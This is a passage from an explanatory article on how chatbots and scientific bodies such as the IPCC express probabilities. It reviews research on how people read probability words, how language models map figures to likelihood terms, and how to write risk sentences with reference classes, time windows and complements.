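| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

The last two models did worse than a model that ignored the word and always answered 50, which would have an average error of about 25 points. Small models are therefore a poor choice for turning probabilities into words. Even a model with a low error could mislead readers, for example by consistently writing "unlikely" for 45%.

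Some errors came from giving the probability of the wrong event. When one small model had to explain its figure for "almost certain", it gave 1%, its estimate of how often such an oddly punctuated phrase would appear in ordinary text.

Models may use probability phrases less consistently in their own answers than when they define them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each phrase when GPT-4o answered a set of science questions. The average was 36% for "very likely" and 71% for "I think", the reverse of what most readers would expect. GPT-4o is an old model. The figure for "likely" was exactly zero, which suggests that some phrases appeared in very few answers.

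A model's own beliefs can also distort how it reads someone else's words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Seven of the models matched the typical human answer more closely than individual people did.

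The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them false. Maria's "likely" should mean the same thing whether or not she is right, but the six best models gave the expressions numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, with a gap of 49.5 points for "possible." People showed a much smaller difference between true and false statements.

This matters when a chatbot summarises a document. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies in which scientists called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but described only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Scepticism about vaccines causing autism was correct, but neither headline kept the level of certainty the scientists had expressed. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but a chatbot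 that passes on a probability should keep the source's own number or word and add any disagreement separately.

### When to give a word, a number or both

Words are easy to read and don't suggest more precision than the evidence allows. A chatbot that writes "37%" seems to have measured something, even if it has only guessed. Professionals often share this worry. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts at first resisted putting figures such as "1/10" after their probability words, partly because readers might think someone had calculated them. The analysts got used to it over an eight-year trial, and the trial's organiser reported that people paid closer attention to their judgements. His account has no comparison group, but it suggests the resistance can fade. A rounded figure or a range, such as "roughly 30–40%", also eases much of the worry about false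 precision.

Numbers let users compare options and combine risks. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* adds that numbers can come directly from statistics, though it warns that people's intuitive estimates tend to be overconfident, and a model's can be too. Giving a number lets people find out when an estimate is wrong, though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. If a chatbot calls 100 events "likely" and 55 of them happen, nobody can tell whether it was overconfident without knowing what probability "likely" stood for.

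The case for numbers is stronger for chatbots than for intelligence analysts. A government department can train its analysts and readers to use one scale of probability words, but members of the public have no such training and tend to ignore a scale they have to click to see. When a chatbot has a sound figure, it should therefore state the figure and its reference class in the same sentence.

Adding a word can help users who don't know whether a figure is high or low, but the number should come first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance" and the two together in either order. When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people were more inclined to choose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it, as if the word meant something that never happens. Most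 answers were too low when people saw only the number, but fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one when the word followed it. This is one experiment with one word, so it supports putting the number first only tentatively.

For a rare but severe outcome, it is better to give the number without a phrase such as "very unlikely". An AI system that writes "About 9 in 100 patients over 70 have a serious complication, which is very unlikely" is telling the patient how to feel about a risk that she may find alarming. A comparison would be more useful, such as the rate for younger patients or for patients who do not have the operation.

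If there is no sound figure, the chatbot should not invent one. Kent would have written "possible", but users don't know his rule, so the answer has to say in full what it means, such as "This can happen, but I found no figures on how often." A word alone is enough when every reasonable reading of it leads to the same action. For example, "It will probably be cooler by the sea" is enough for someone who asks whether to take a jumper to the coast.

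## Using a fixed scale: lessons from the IPCC

Intelligence agencies can train their readers to use a scale of probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a harder task because its readers include journalists and the public as well as governments. It calls its fixed vocabulary for likelihood and confidence "calibrated language". "Calibrated" here means that each term has an agreed definition, not that anyone has checked whether the IPCC's 90% claims come true 90% of the time.

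### How the scale works

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors can describe a finding by its likelihood or by their confidence in it. The likelihood terms stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
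| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike those in Directive 203. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Officially, "likely" means only that the probability is at least about 66%, but a reader who knows that "very likely" was also available may assume that the probability is below 90%.

To decide how confident they are in a finding, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, and authors can assign different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%.

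The choice between the two scales depends on how much the authors know:

1. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.
2. If they know the direction or rough size of a change but not its probability, they give a confidence level where they can.
3. If they can estimate a probability and have high or very high confidence in the finding, they use a likelihood term and may leave the confidence level out.
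4. If they know the probability more exactly, they should preferably give figures, such as "90–95%", instead of a term.
5. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact.

The IPCC tells its authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. The same rule would help chatbots, because a user can't tell a 50% based on evidence from a 50% that means "no idea".

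### Decoding a finding

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes how they did this in 2021 for the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report. One of the volume's findings, rated "virtually certain", was that temperatures will keep rising more on land than at the ocean surface.

"Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, in this case that land warms more than ocean. The figure is a credence rather than a share of the land or of future years, because there is only one Earth to observe. A likelihood term without a confidence level also implies that the authors' confidence is high or very high, but only readers who know the rule could infer this.

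The sentence gives no time window. When Germany's delegation asked why the finding was not a statement of fact, the authors replied that natural variability can be high in the near term or at low levels of warming. The remaining doubt therefore seems to be mainly about short periods. A version for lay readers could be "Scientists are at least 99% sure that land will keep warming more than the sea, although a few years may not follow the pattern."

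### What has changed since 2010

The IPCC arrived at common rules slowly. In its first report, only the physical scientists used formal uncertainty language. The first attempt at a standard came with the third report, and for the fourth, each of the three working groups could choose its own approach. The 2010 note set a single approach for all three groups, and authors used it for the fifth and sixth reports.

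The scale has stayed the same, but IPCC authors have used it more often and added some wording of their own. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) traces "low likelihood" to the 2021 report, where it appears 115 times, compared with 99 for "unlikely".

Critics have asked for larger changes. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. A preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, argues that confidence levels often come from expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. It proposes new rules for evidence on past climate policies.

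The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023 and was still using the 2010 guidance note in early 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop that February cites the note as the basis for confidence statements, though the panel has not endorsed this material. The guidance may change during the cycle, because one aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's methods, including its uncertainty assessments. The cycle's first report, on cities, is due in March 2027, according to an IPCC press release.

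### How the public reads the terms

The psychologist David Budescu has led several experiments on whether people understand these terms as the IPCC intends. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports the first, in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences, most of them taken word for word from the IPCC's 2007 report. Participants estimated the probability each sentence's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of meanings, and others saw a range printed beside each term.

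People who saw no printed range gave a median estimate of 86% for "very likely", close to the official minimum of 90%. Their median for "very unlikely" was 33%, far above the official maximum of 10% and no lower than their median for "unlikely". Printing the range raised the median for "very likely" to 90% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

Difficult sentences may explain some of the trouble with "very unlikely". For example, the researchers reversed one of the IPCC's sentences to say it was very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who missed one of the two negatives would have given a high number.

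A much larger study followed in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, who worked on it, puts the number of responses at 10,792. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table to consult, and the other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that agreed with the official meaning:

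| Term | With the table | With the range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The share rose from 27% to 40% overall and roughly doubled for the two most extreme terms. The printed range also made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The direction of this error is less informative than it seems, because all four official ranges end at 0% or 100%, so any estimate outside them must miss towards 50% or past it. The size of the error is more informative. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports from Budescu's research that the public's average estimate for "very likely" was 62%, 28 points below the official minimum.

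Surprisingly, 60% of estimates were inconsistent with a range printed in the same sentence. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues described in Section 5, 82% of best estimates fell inside a range printed in brackets. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that some people may have let their own views of climate change affect their answers. The IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are also narrower, so estimates can more easily fall outside them. "Very unlikely" covers 10 percentage points on the IPCC scale and 15 on the US intelligence scale.

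Budescu recommends changing the definitions as well as printing them. He and other colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans use the words, then applied them to the Australian and British answers. About 40% of the estimates agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The answers were the same, so nobody had understood the sentences any better. But if authors used the words as their readers do, fewer readers would need to look up the definitions.

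The IPCC adopted neither proposal for its sixth report. N. H. Ravindranath, one of its authors, told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. Negotiators who have worked with the scale for years may well understand it, but that is poor evidence that the public does.

### What "unlikely" suggests about scientists

Two phrases that convey the same probability can give different impressions of the evidence. Juanchich and colleagues tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist said either that a 3 °C rise was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. People gave the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%. But 48% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with the others, compared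 with 22% for "a small possibility".

A debate may encourage people to infer disagreement, so another experiment used statements attributed to the IPCC. Each of 802 people read one statement about global warming and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

| Statement | Average number thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3 °C | 59 |
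| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3 °C | 62 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 |

Juanchich and colleagues explain the gap by where each phrase directs attention. "Unlikely" makes people think of reasons why something won't happen, while "a small probability" makes them think of reasons why it might. Speakers also often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. The percentage range worked like "a small probability", which is another reason to prefer numbers.

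People's own beliefs probably contributed. Someone who expects severe warming may think "unlikely to reach 3 °C" is wrong and assume that many scientists think so too. This explanation fits a later experiment, in which the wording had little or no effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming was higher than people expected. The four statements in the table caused similar levels of concern, so that experiment does not show that "unlikely" made people less worried.

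"Unlikely" can also change which outcome people imagine. In one task, people used a graph of model results to complete a sentence about sea-level rise. Of those given "unlikely", 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". A patient told that serious complications are "unlikely" might similarly picture something that never happens, although these experiments didn't test medical risks.

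### What an IPCC probability refers to

The IPCC applies the same terms to very different claims. In a sentence used in Budescu's 2009 experiment, the IPCC described sea level about 125,000 years ago as "likely" 4 to 6 metres higher than in the 20th century. Sea level either was in that range or was not, so "likely" expresses a degree of belief about a single fact.

Other sentences are about how often something happens. In "It is very likely that heat waves will continue to become more frequent," "very likely" describes the chance that the frequency will keep rising, not the frequency itself. Suppose heat waves now hit a town in one summer out of ten and will later hit it in two out of ten. The IPCC's statement would be correct for this town, yet the chance of a heat wave in any one summer would rise to only 20%. Someone who took "very likely" as the chance of a heat wave next summer would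 greatly overestimate it.

Even government delegates can confuse two percentages in one finding. *Uncertainty* reports that during the 2021 approval, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to calling something the "dominant" cause and argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely", not "very likely". In a sentence about causes, "more than 50%" would normally be the share of the change due to that cause, and "very likely" would be the probability that the share is that large. The objection may have been tactical, since the delegation often used such points to slow the proceedings.

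A likelihood term can also come from counting simulations. If 70 of 100 climate model runs show an outcome, 70% is a frequency, and its reference class is the runs. It is a sound credence about the real climate only if the runs represent what could happen. All the models may reflect the same incomplete understanding of the climate, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

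Many projections also depend on a condition, usually a scenario for future greenhouse gas emissions. One projection that Juanchich and colleagues used is that warming of more than 2 °C is unlikely if emissions are low. Without the condition, this becomes "Warming of more than 2 °C is unlikely", a reassuring forecast that the evidence may not support.

Some invented figures show how much the claim can change. Suppose the chance of passing 2 °C is 20% with low emissions and 90% with higher ones, and that low emissions have a 30% chance of happening. Then

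P(over 2 °C) = (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.69

So an outcome that is "unlikely" under the condition is "likely" overall. Someone who wants the overall figure also has to estimate the chance of each scenario, which depends on politics and economics as well as physics. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore ask authors to report how certain they are of a conditional finding separately from how certain they are of its cause.

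A condition, like Hájek's "given" phrase in Section 4, restricts the reference class, in this case to futures with low emissions. Chatbots often give conditional answers without stating the condition. "Your savings will probably last until you are 90" might be true if the user spends £1,500 a month but false if she spends £2,000. An answer should state any condition that is in real doubt or that the user can change. If she is still choosing how much to spend, a probability for each amount would be more useful than a single overall one.

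### Whether a chatbot could use the scale

A chatbot would have to choose the right term every time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could do this. Each model received 100 slightly different probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer, which another system had supposedly produced. The model had to summarise these with one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and choose one of seven terms for how certain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

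The consistency score measures how often a model gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question. The score they call calibration mainly tests whether a model uses stronger terms for higher probabilities. A model also loses points if it leaves some terms unused. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Consistency (likelihood) | Calibration (likelihood) | Calibration (certainty) |
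|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

High consistency shows little by itself, because a model that always answered "likely" would score 1. Giving the models the exact probability and a measure of its certainty did not improve their calibration, so their main difficulty was choosing the words. Most of the nine models were small. GPT-5.4, the strongest, handled likelihood almost perfectly. Its terms were also close to their official meanings, missing the middle of each range by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the others missed by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

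The low scores for certainty are harder to interpret. Under the scoring formula, a model that used only two of the seven terms could not score above 0.36 (log 2 / log 7), even if it always put them in the right order. All the models used only a few moderate terms. That may have been reasonable, because even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. There is no published scale for deciding whether this is "highly certain" or "somewhat uncertain". When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

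If a chatbot already has a probability, a few lines of ordinary software can find the matching term on a fixed scale without error. It is harder to make sure that the user knows what the term means. IPCC reports include a table of meanings, but a chatbot's answer may be all that the user sees. Even when the table was one click away, participants in an online survey by Budescu's group opened it only about one time in eight.

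Even if users never read it, a published key would stop a chatbot from calling the same risk "likely" in one conversation and "possible" in another. It would also let outsiders check whether at least 66% of the claims the chatbot called "likely" came true. But these benefits wouldn't help users understand an answer.

It is better to use the fixed scale internally and give users the number. If a product has to use the scale's words, it should print the range beside them every time, and the ranges should not overlap. Budescu suggests that authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". The answer still has to name the reference class and any condition.

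## Writing the sentence

A designer who has a sound number and a suitable class still has to fit them into a sentence that most users will read only once. A complete sentence has six parts:

| Part | Example | What a user may think without it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | About 3 of every 10 | The risk could be anything from slight to serious |
| Class | adults who start this drug | The figure counts doses or days |
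| Event | feel sick at least once | The figure measures how sick people feel |
| Time window | in the first month, | A monthly risk is a yearly one |
| Complement | and the other 7 do not, | Everyone is affected to some degree |
| Source | according to the drug's main trial. | The chatbot worked out the figure for this user |

The complement is the number of cases in which the event doesn't happen. The examples, read from top to bottom, form one sentence: "About 3 of every 10 adults who start this drug feel sick at least once in the first month, and the other 7 do not, according to the drug's main trial."

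Much of this is standard advice in medicine. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for developers of patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which has no reference class. It treats "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" as equally good. A percentage can therefore replace the count, as long as the sentence keeps the reference class and the time window.

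### Five answers rewritten

The contraception figures below come from the statement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) quoted in Section 2. The other figures are invented.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow." | "On about 3 of every 10 days with a forecast like tomorrow's, it rains at your home at some time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and on the other 7 it stays dry (National Weather Service forecast: 30%)." |
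| Contraception | "Condoms are 85–98% effective." | "About 2 of every 100 women who rely on condoms and use them correctly every time get pregnant within a year, and 98 do not. With typical use, about 15 get pregnant and 85 do not (CDC)." |
| Screening result | "Your result is positive, and the test is 90% accurate." | "About 108 of every 1,000 people who take this screening test get a positive result like yours. Of those 108, 9 have the disease and 99 do not (national screening programme)." |
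| Election | "Rivera has a 70% chance of winning." | "Rivera will probably win the presidency on 8 November. About 7 of every 10 political forecasts that this chatbot gave a 70% chance came true, and 3 did not (published record, 2025–26)." |
| Factual answer | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Confidence: 85%." | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. About 85 of every 100 history answers that this chatbot gives with this much confidence are correct, and 15 are wrong (tests of the current version)." |

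The rain answer counts "days with a forecast like tomorrow's" because "days like tomorrow" does not make clear what the days have in common. The wording assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, a property that the American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* describes as highly desirable. If a weather app exaggerates the chance of rain, the rewritten sentence is false for that app. "At your home" distinguishes rain there from rain anywhere in the area, and "at some time between" makes clear that the figure covers the whole period. The original 30% stays in brackets so that the user can recognise it elsewhere.

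Saying that it rains in 30% of computer simulations can confuse readers, even though it might seem more accurate because many forecasts come from simulations. *Not as gloomy as we thought* asked 121 people what such a statement was counting, and only 60% chose simulations, while 29% chose forecasters. For the statement about "days like tomorrow", 69% chose days. Similarly, if an election forecaster writes "Rivera wins in 7 of 10 simulations", some readers may think that 7 of 10 experts expect Rivera to win.

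The original range in the contraception answer, "85–98%", combined two classes, couples who use condoms typically and couples who use them perfectly. A user can't tell that from the range and may read it as uncertainty about a single figure. The word "effective" also doesn't specify the event, pregnancy, or the one-year period the figures cover.

The new sentences give both pregnancies and non-pregnancies because reporting only one of them makes that one seem more likely. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence as part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a large review of research on presenting health figures to lay people. In all 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought the outcome more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure.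 For bad outcomes, four of eight findings showed the same effect and the other four showed no effect.

The screening answer needs the most arithmetic. "90% accurate" here means that the test detects 90% of people who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. If 10 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the test finds 9 of them. It also gives a false alarm to 99 of the 990 healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is therefore

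P(disease | positive) = 9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%, not 90%. The result still tells the user something, because her chance of having the disease was only 1% before the test.

Counts that all come from one group of people are called natural frequencies. The rewrite uses them so that the user can see that the 9 people are among the 108, and the 108 are among the 1,000. Naming a class for each percentage separately may not work as well. In the experiments in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, people did about as well when separate percentages referred to one person as when they referred to a share of a sample, although a later re-analysis found that people gave fewer correct answers to problems about individuals.

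*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 participants, compared natural frequencies with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio says how many times more common a positive result is among people with the disease than among people without it. In this example it is 9 (90% divided by 10%). Participants found natural frequencies much easier to understand, but natural frequencies also made them think the test was less accurate. Some users will probably lose confidence in a useful test after reading about 99 false alarms, so the answer should also explain what the follow-up test can show.

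The election answer gives the share of the chatbot's own forecasts that came true. It doesn't say that Rivera would win "7 of every 10 elections like this one", because nobody has counted such elections. It says "win the presidency" because a reader could otherwise take 70% for Rivera's share of the vote. Mentioning that three in ten forecasts failed prepares the user for a defeat, which would not show that the forecast was bad. A chatbot with no record of past forecasts can't write the answer's second sentence, and should instead say what its forecast is based on, such as the latest polls.

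The phrase "15 are wrong" has a similar effect in the answer about the canal. The rewrite counts whole answers, so a user is less likely to think that 85% of the answer is accurate, as some people did in Section 3. The 85 has to come from test results, not from the score the model wrote.

### Whether naming the class helps

The evidence that naming the class improves understanding is weaker than the argument for naming it. In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) studied 1,337 people from the UK and the US to test two possible reasons why people misread rain forecasts. The first was that the forecast names no class, and the second was that a percentage can be a share of many things, including hours and land. Naming the class helped only when the forecast also made the target area explicit. Replacing the percentage with a word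 such as "likely" did not help, even though such a word is not a share of anything.

The area may matter because a forecast that mentions days but no place leaves the user wondering where it will rain, and she may take the percentage as the answer. This explanation is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the class and the place belong in the same sentence.

*Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that other attempts to clarify the reference class in rain forecasts have helped only slightly or not at all. Its explanation is that the correct answer in many surveys is hard to picture. People chose a correct answer about simulations more often than the usual one about "days like tomorrow". They may understand forecasts better than surveys suggest, or they may only prefer an answer that is easier to read.

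Stating the complement, such as the chance of no rain, has more direct support. In the last of three experiments in *Probability of Precipitation* (Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols, 2009), students were less likely to mistake the percentage for a share of the time or area when the forecast included the chance of no rain. The researchers also tried adding a pie chart, but the University of Washington mentions no such gain from it. The mistakes also seemed to affect behaviour, since students who made them in the first experiment were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella.

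*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies for weather forecasters, finds no consistent advantage for percentages or frequencies. In one of the studies, frequencies reduced errors, but most of the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reference class. In another, the format made little difference unless it helped people picture one set inside another. Both results suggest that "30% of adults who start this drug" should work about as well as "3 of every 10 adults who start this drug", and that both should work better than "a 30% chance".

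A sentence can name the reference class and still define the event badly. Ripberger and colleagues, whose work the National Weather Service supported, say a rain forecast is generally accepted to mean that it rains *somewhere* in the area on a given percentage of days like today. The Weather Service defines it as the chance of rain at any given point in the area. A chatbot that copied Ripberger and colleagues' wording would name the class, days like today, but still mislead someone about the chance of rain at her house.

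Medical research is extensive but less helpful here than one might expect. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers 218 findings on whether people could find or remember a figure, pick the larger of two, put one in the right category, or calculate with it. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient, and none of the tasks required people to say what the figure was a percentage of. Someone could remember "30%" perfectly and do every calculation correctly while believing it referred to doses.

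### How the format changes the size of a risk

Frequency statements may make the class clearer, but they can also make a risk more frightening. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) surveyed 409 members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry, who read case summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders and judged whether each would harm someone within six months of discharge. They saw a patient as much more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency rather than a comparable probability. Clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind.

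The clinicians' own estimates, by contrast, were lower on average when they gave them as frequencies than when they gave them as probabilities. But at any given level, they rated a patient as a higher risk if the estimate was a frequency. People who choose 10 in 100 may therefore not feel the same degree of danger as people who choose 10%.

A follow-up study, *Communicating Violence Risk*, surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies again led to more cautious decisions, and so did vivid descriptions of the violence, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. The effect may therefore be strongest in people who can easily imagine the outcome. Neither study shows which format led to better decisions. Clinicians may underestimate the danger when they read "20% likely" or overestimate it when they picture 20 attacks.

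Lay people's reactions to the two formats are less consistent. Five findings in the Making Numbers Meaningful review compared percentages with counts out of 100 or a similar round number, and none showed a significant difference in how likely people thought the event was. But these studies did not measure worry, which is where Slovic's explanation would predict a difference. Two other studies did find that counts raised the perceived risk:

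- In an experiment reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as 11 points higher when it was "x in 100" than when it was a percentage, and 13 points higher when it was "x in 1,000".
- In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought they were more likely to get side effects after reading frequencies than after reading percentages in three of four scenarios. They also rated their personal risk well above the figures they had read.

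The second result matters because expecting a side effect can help cause it (the nocebo effect). In the same three scenarios, people expected fewer side effects when the wording was positive. This is another reason to mention the 7 patients in 10 who have no side effects, although doing so may not completely cancel the effect of saying how many do.

Research on graphics also supports mentioning the people who are not affected. According to Ancker and colleagues, there is strong evidence that a risk looks larger when a picture shows only the people affected, such as 4 coloured figures, than when it shows them among 96 white ones. A sentence that says "4 people" and never mentions the other 96 may have a similar effect. Emphasising the total number of people doesn't seem to be enough, since printing it in bold red made no difference to how large the risk seemed in one experiment.

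#### "1 in X" and changing denominators

The format to avoid is "1 in X", as in "1 in 25 patients". In 16 findings, it made risks seem larger than percentages or counts out of a round number did, while six findings showed no such effect. In the COVID-19 study, it raised the perceived risk by 30 points compared with a percentage, over twice as much as "x in 100" did. The usual explanation for the smaller effects, that people notice the first number more than the second, can't explain why 1 in 10 seems larger than 10 in 100. A chatbot that describes one treatment's risk as "1 in 25" and another's as "4%" could make identical risks seem different.

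"1 in X" also makes comparisons harder because a larger X means a smaller risk. Someone choosing between risks of 1 in 25 and 1 in 40 has to notice that 1 in 40 is the smaller risk. With the same denominator, the risks are 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000, and the smaller number is the smaller risk. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) checked 35 recommendations for patient decision aids against the Making Numbers Meaningful findings and found strong evidence for keeping denominators the same and for avoiding "1 in X".

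Evidence is mixed on whether a larger denominator makes the same risk seem larger. Most experiments found no difference, but two older ones suggested that people's feelings depend more on the number affected than on the size of the group. In one study, pictures with larger groups increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones. The denominator should therefore be the smallest round number that gives whole-number counts for every risk in the answer. If one side effect occurs in 4% of patients and another in 0.3%, the answer should give the risks as 40 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000.

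Whole numbers are also easier to remember. In a large study that Ancker and colleagues cite, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was given as a whole-number percentage, and less well with each extra decimal place, up to three. Extra digits can also make a risk seem larger. "About 11%" is therefore better than "10.7%" unless the difference would change a decision.

European medicine leaflets use the phrase "up to 1 in 10 people", which combines the "1 in X" format with an upper limit. One study found that people were less able to pick out the information from a phrase like this than from an exact rate. If the leaflet's source gives the actual count, a chatbot should use it. If the source gives only a range, the chatbot should keep "up to", because 1 in 10 is the top of that range.

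### What the longer sentence costs

The rewritten rain forecast has 39 words, up from 8. Users skim, and someone who stops halfway learns less from the longer version. Extra words may also make a figure harder to remember. In one experiment, people remembered a figure less well when it was written as "N out of every 1,000 people". But in another, people remembered the longer "one out of every X" better than "1:X".

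The best way to save the user's attention is to give fewer figures and cut general reassurance. For example, saying "We cannot predict the future of any one person" seems to make no difference to how people judge a risk. If the sentence giving the probability is still too long, the source can go behind a link. The reference class should stay in the text, because a user who has misread the number has no reason to click.

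### When users misread a named class

Hanoch, Miron-Shatz and Himmelstein (2010), in *Genetic testing and risk interpretation*, found that many people misunderstand a figure even when the text states which group it describes. They showed women a US National Cancer Institute statement about BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes in which some alterations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. It said that 36 to 85% of women with an altered gene develop breast cancer in their lifetime, compared with about 13.2% of women in general. It also gave both figures as counts out of 1,000 and added that women with an altered gene were "3 to 7 times more likely" to develop the disease.

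The women then chose the best interpretation from four, with the statement still on the screen:

| Interpretation | General sample (263 women) | Breast cancer mailing list (207 women) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 to 85% of women with the alterations will develop breast cancer | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| Women with the alterations have a 36% to 85% *higher* chance of breast cancer | 45.6% | 40.1% |
| Women with the alterations will have 36 to 85% of the symptoms | 4.2% | 0.5% |
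| All women aged 36 to 85 will develop breast cancer | 1.5% | 0% |

Most women in the second group had already had a genetic test or breast cancer, so ignorance of the subject can't explain their answers. A woman who made the common mistake of thinking the risk was 36 to 85% higher than 13.2% would greatly underestimate her danger, because that would be a risk of only about 18 to 24%. Women who were better with numbers answered correctly more often, but 36% of them in the first group and 30% in the second still chose a wrong answer.

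This is good evidence that naming the class is not enough, but not that naming it is useless. Few women thought the percentage measured symptoms or referred to everyone in an age range. Nearly all the mistakes were about whether the figure was the risk itself or an increase in risk, which were easy to confuse because the statement put the risk next to a comparison. The survey may also overstate the problem, since some women may have taken "a 36% to 85% higher chance" to mean a chance of 36% to 85%, which is indeed higher. No group saw the statement without the class or without the comparison, so the study can't show how much either contributed.

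A chatbot should therefore leave out "3 to 7 times more likely" and state both risks: "Between 36 and 85 of every 100 women with an altered BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene develop breast cancer in their lifetime. Among women in general, about 13 of every 100 do." Hanoch and colleagues did not test this version, so it may cause other mistakes.

### When a single-event probability is legitimate

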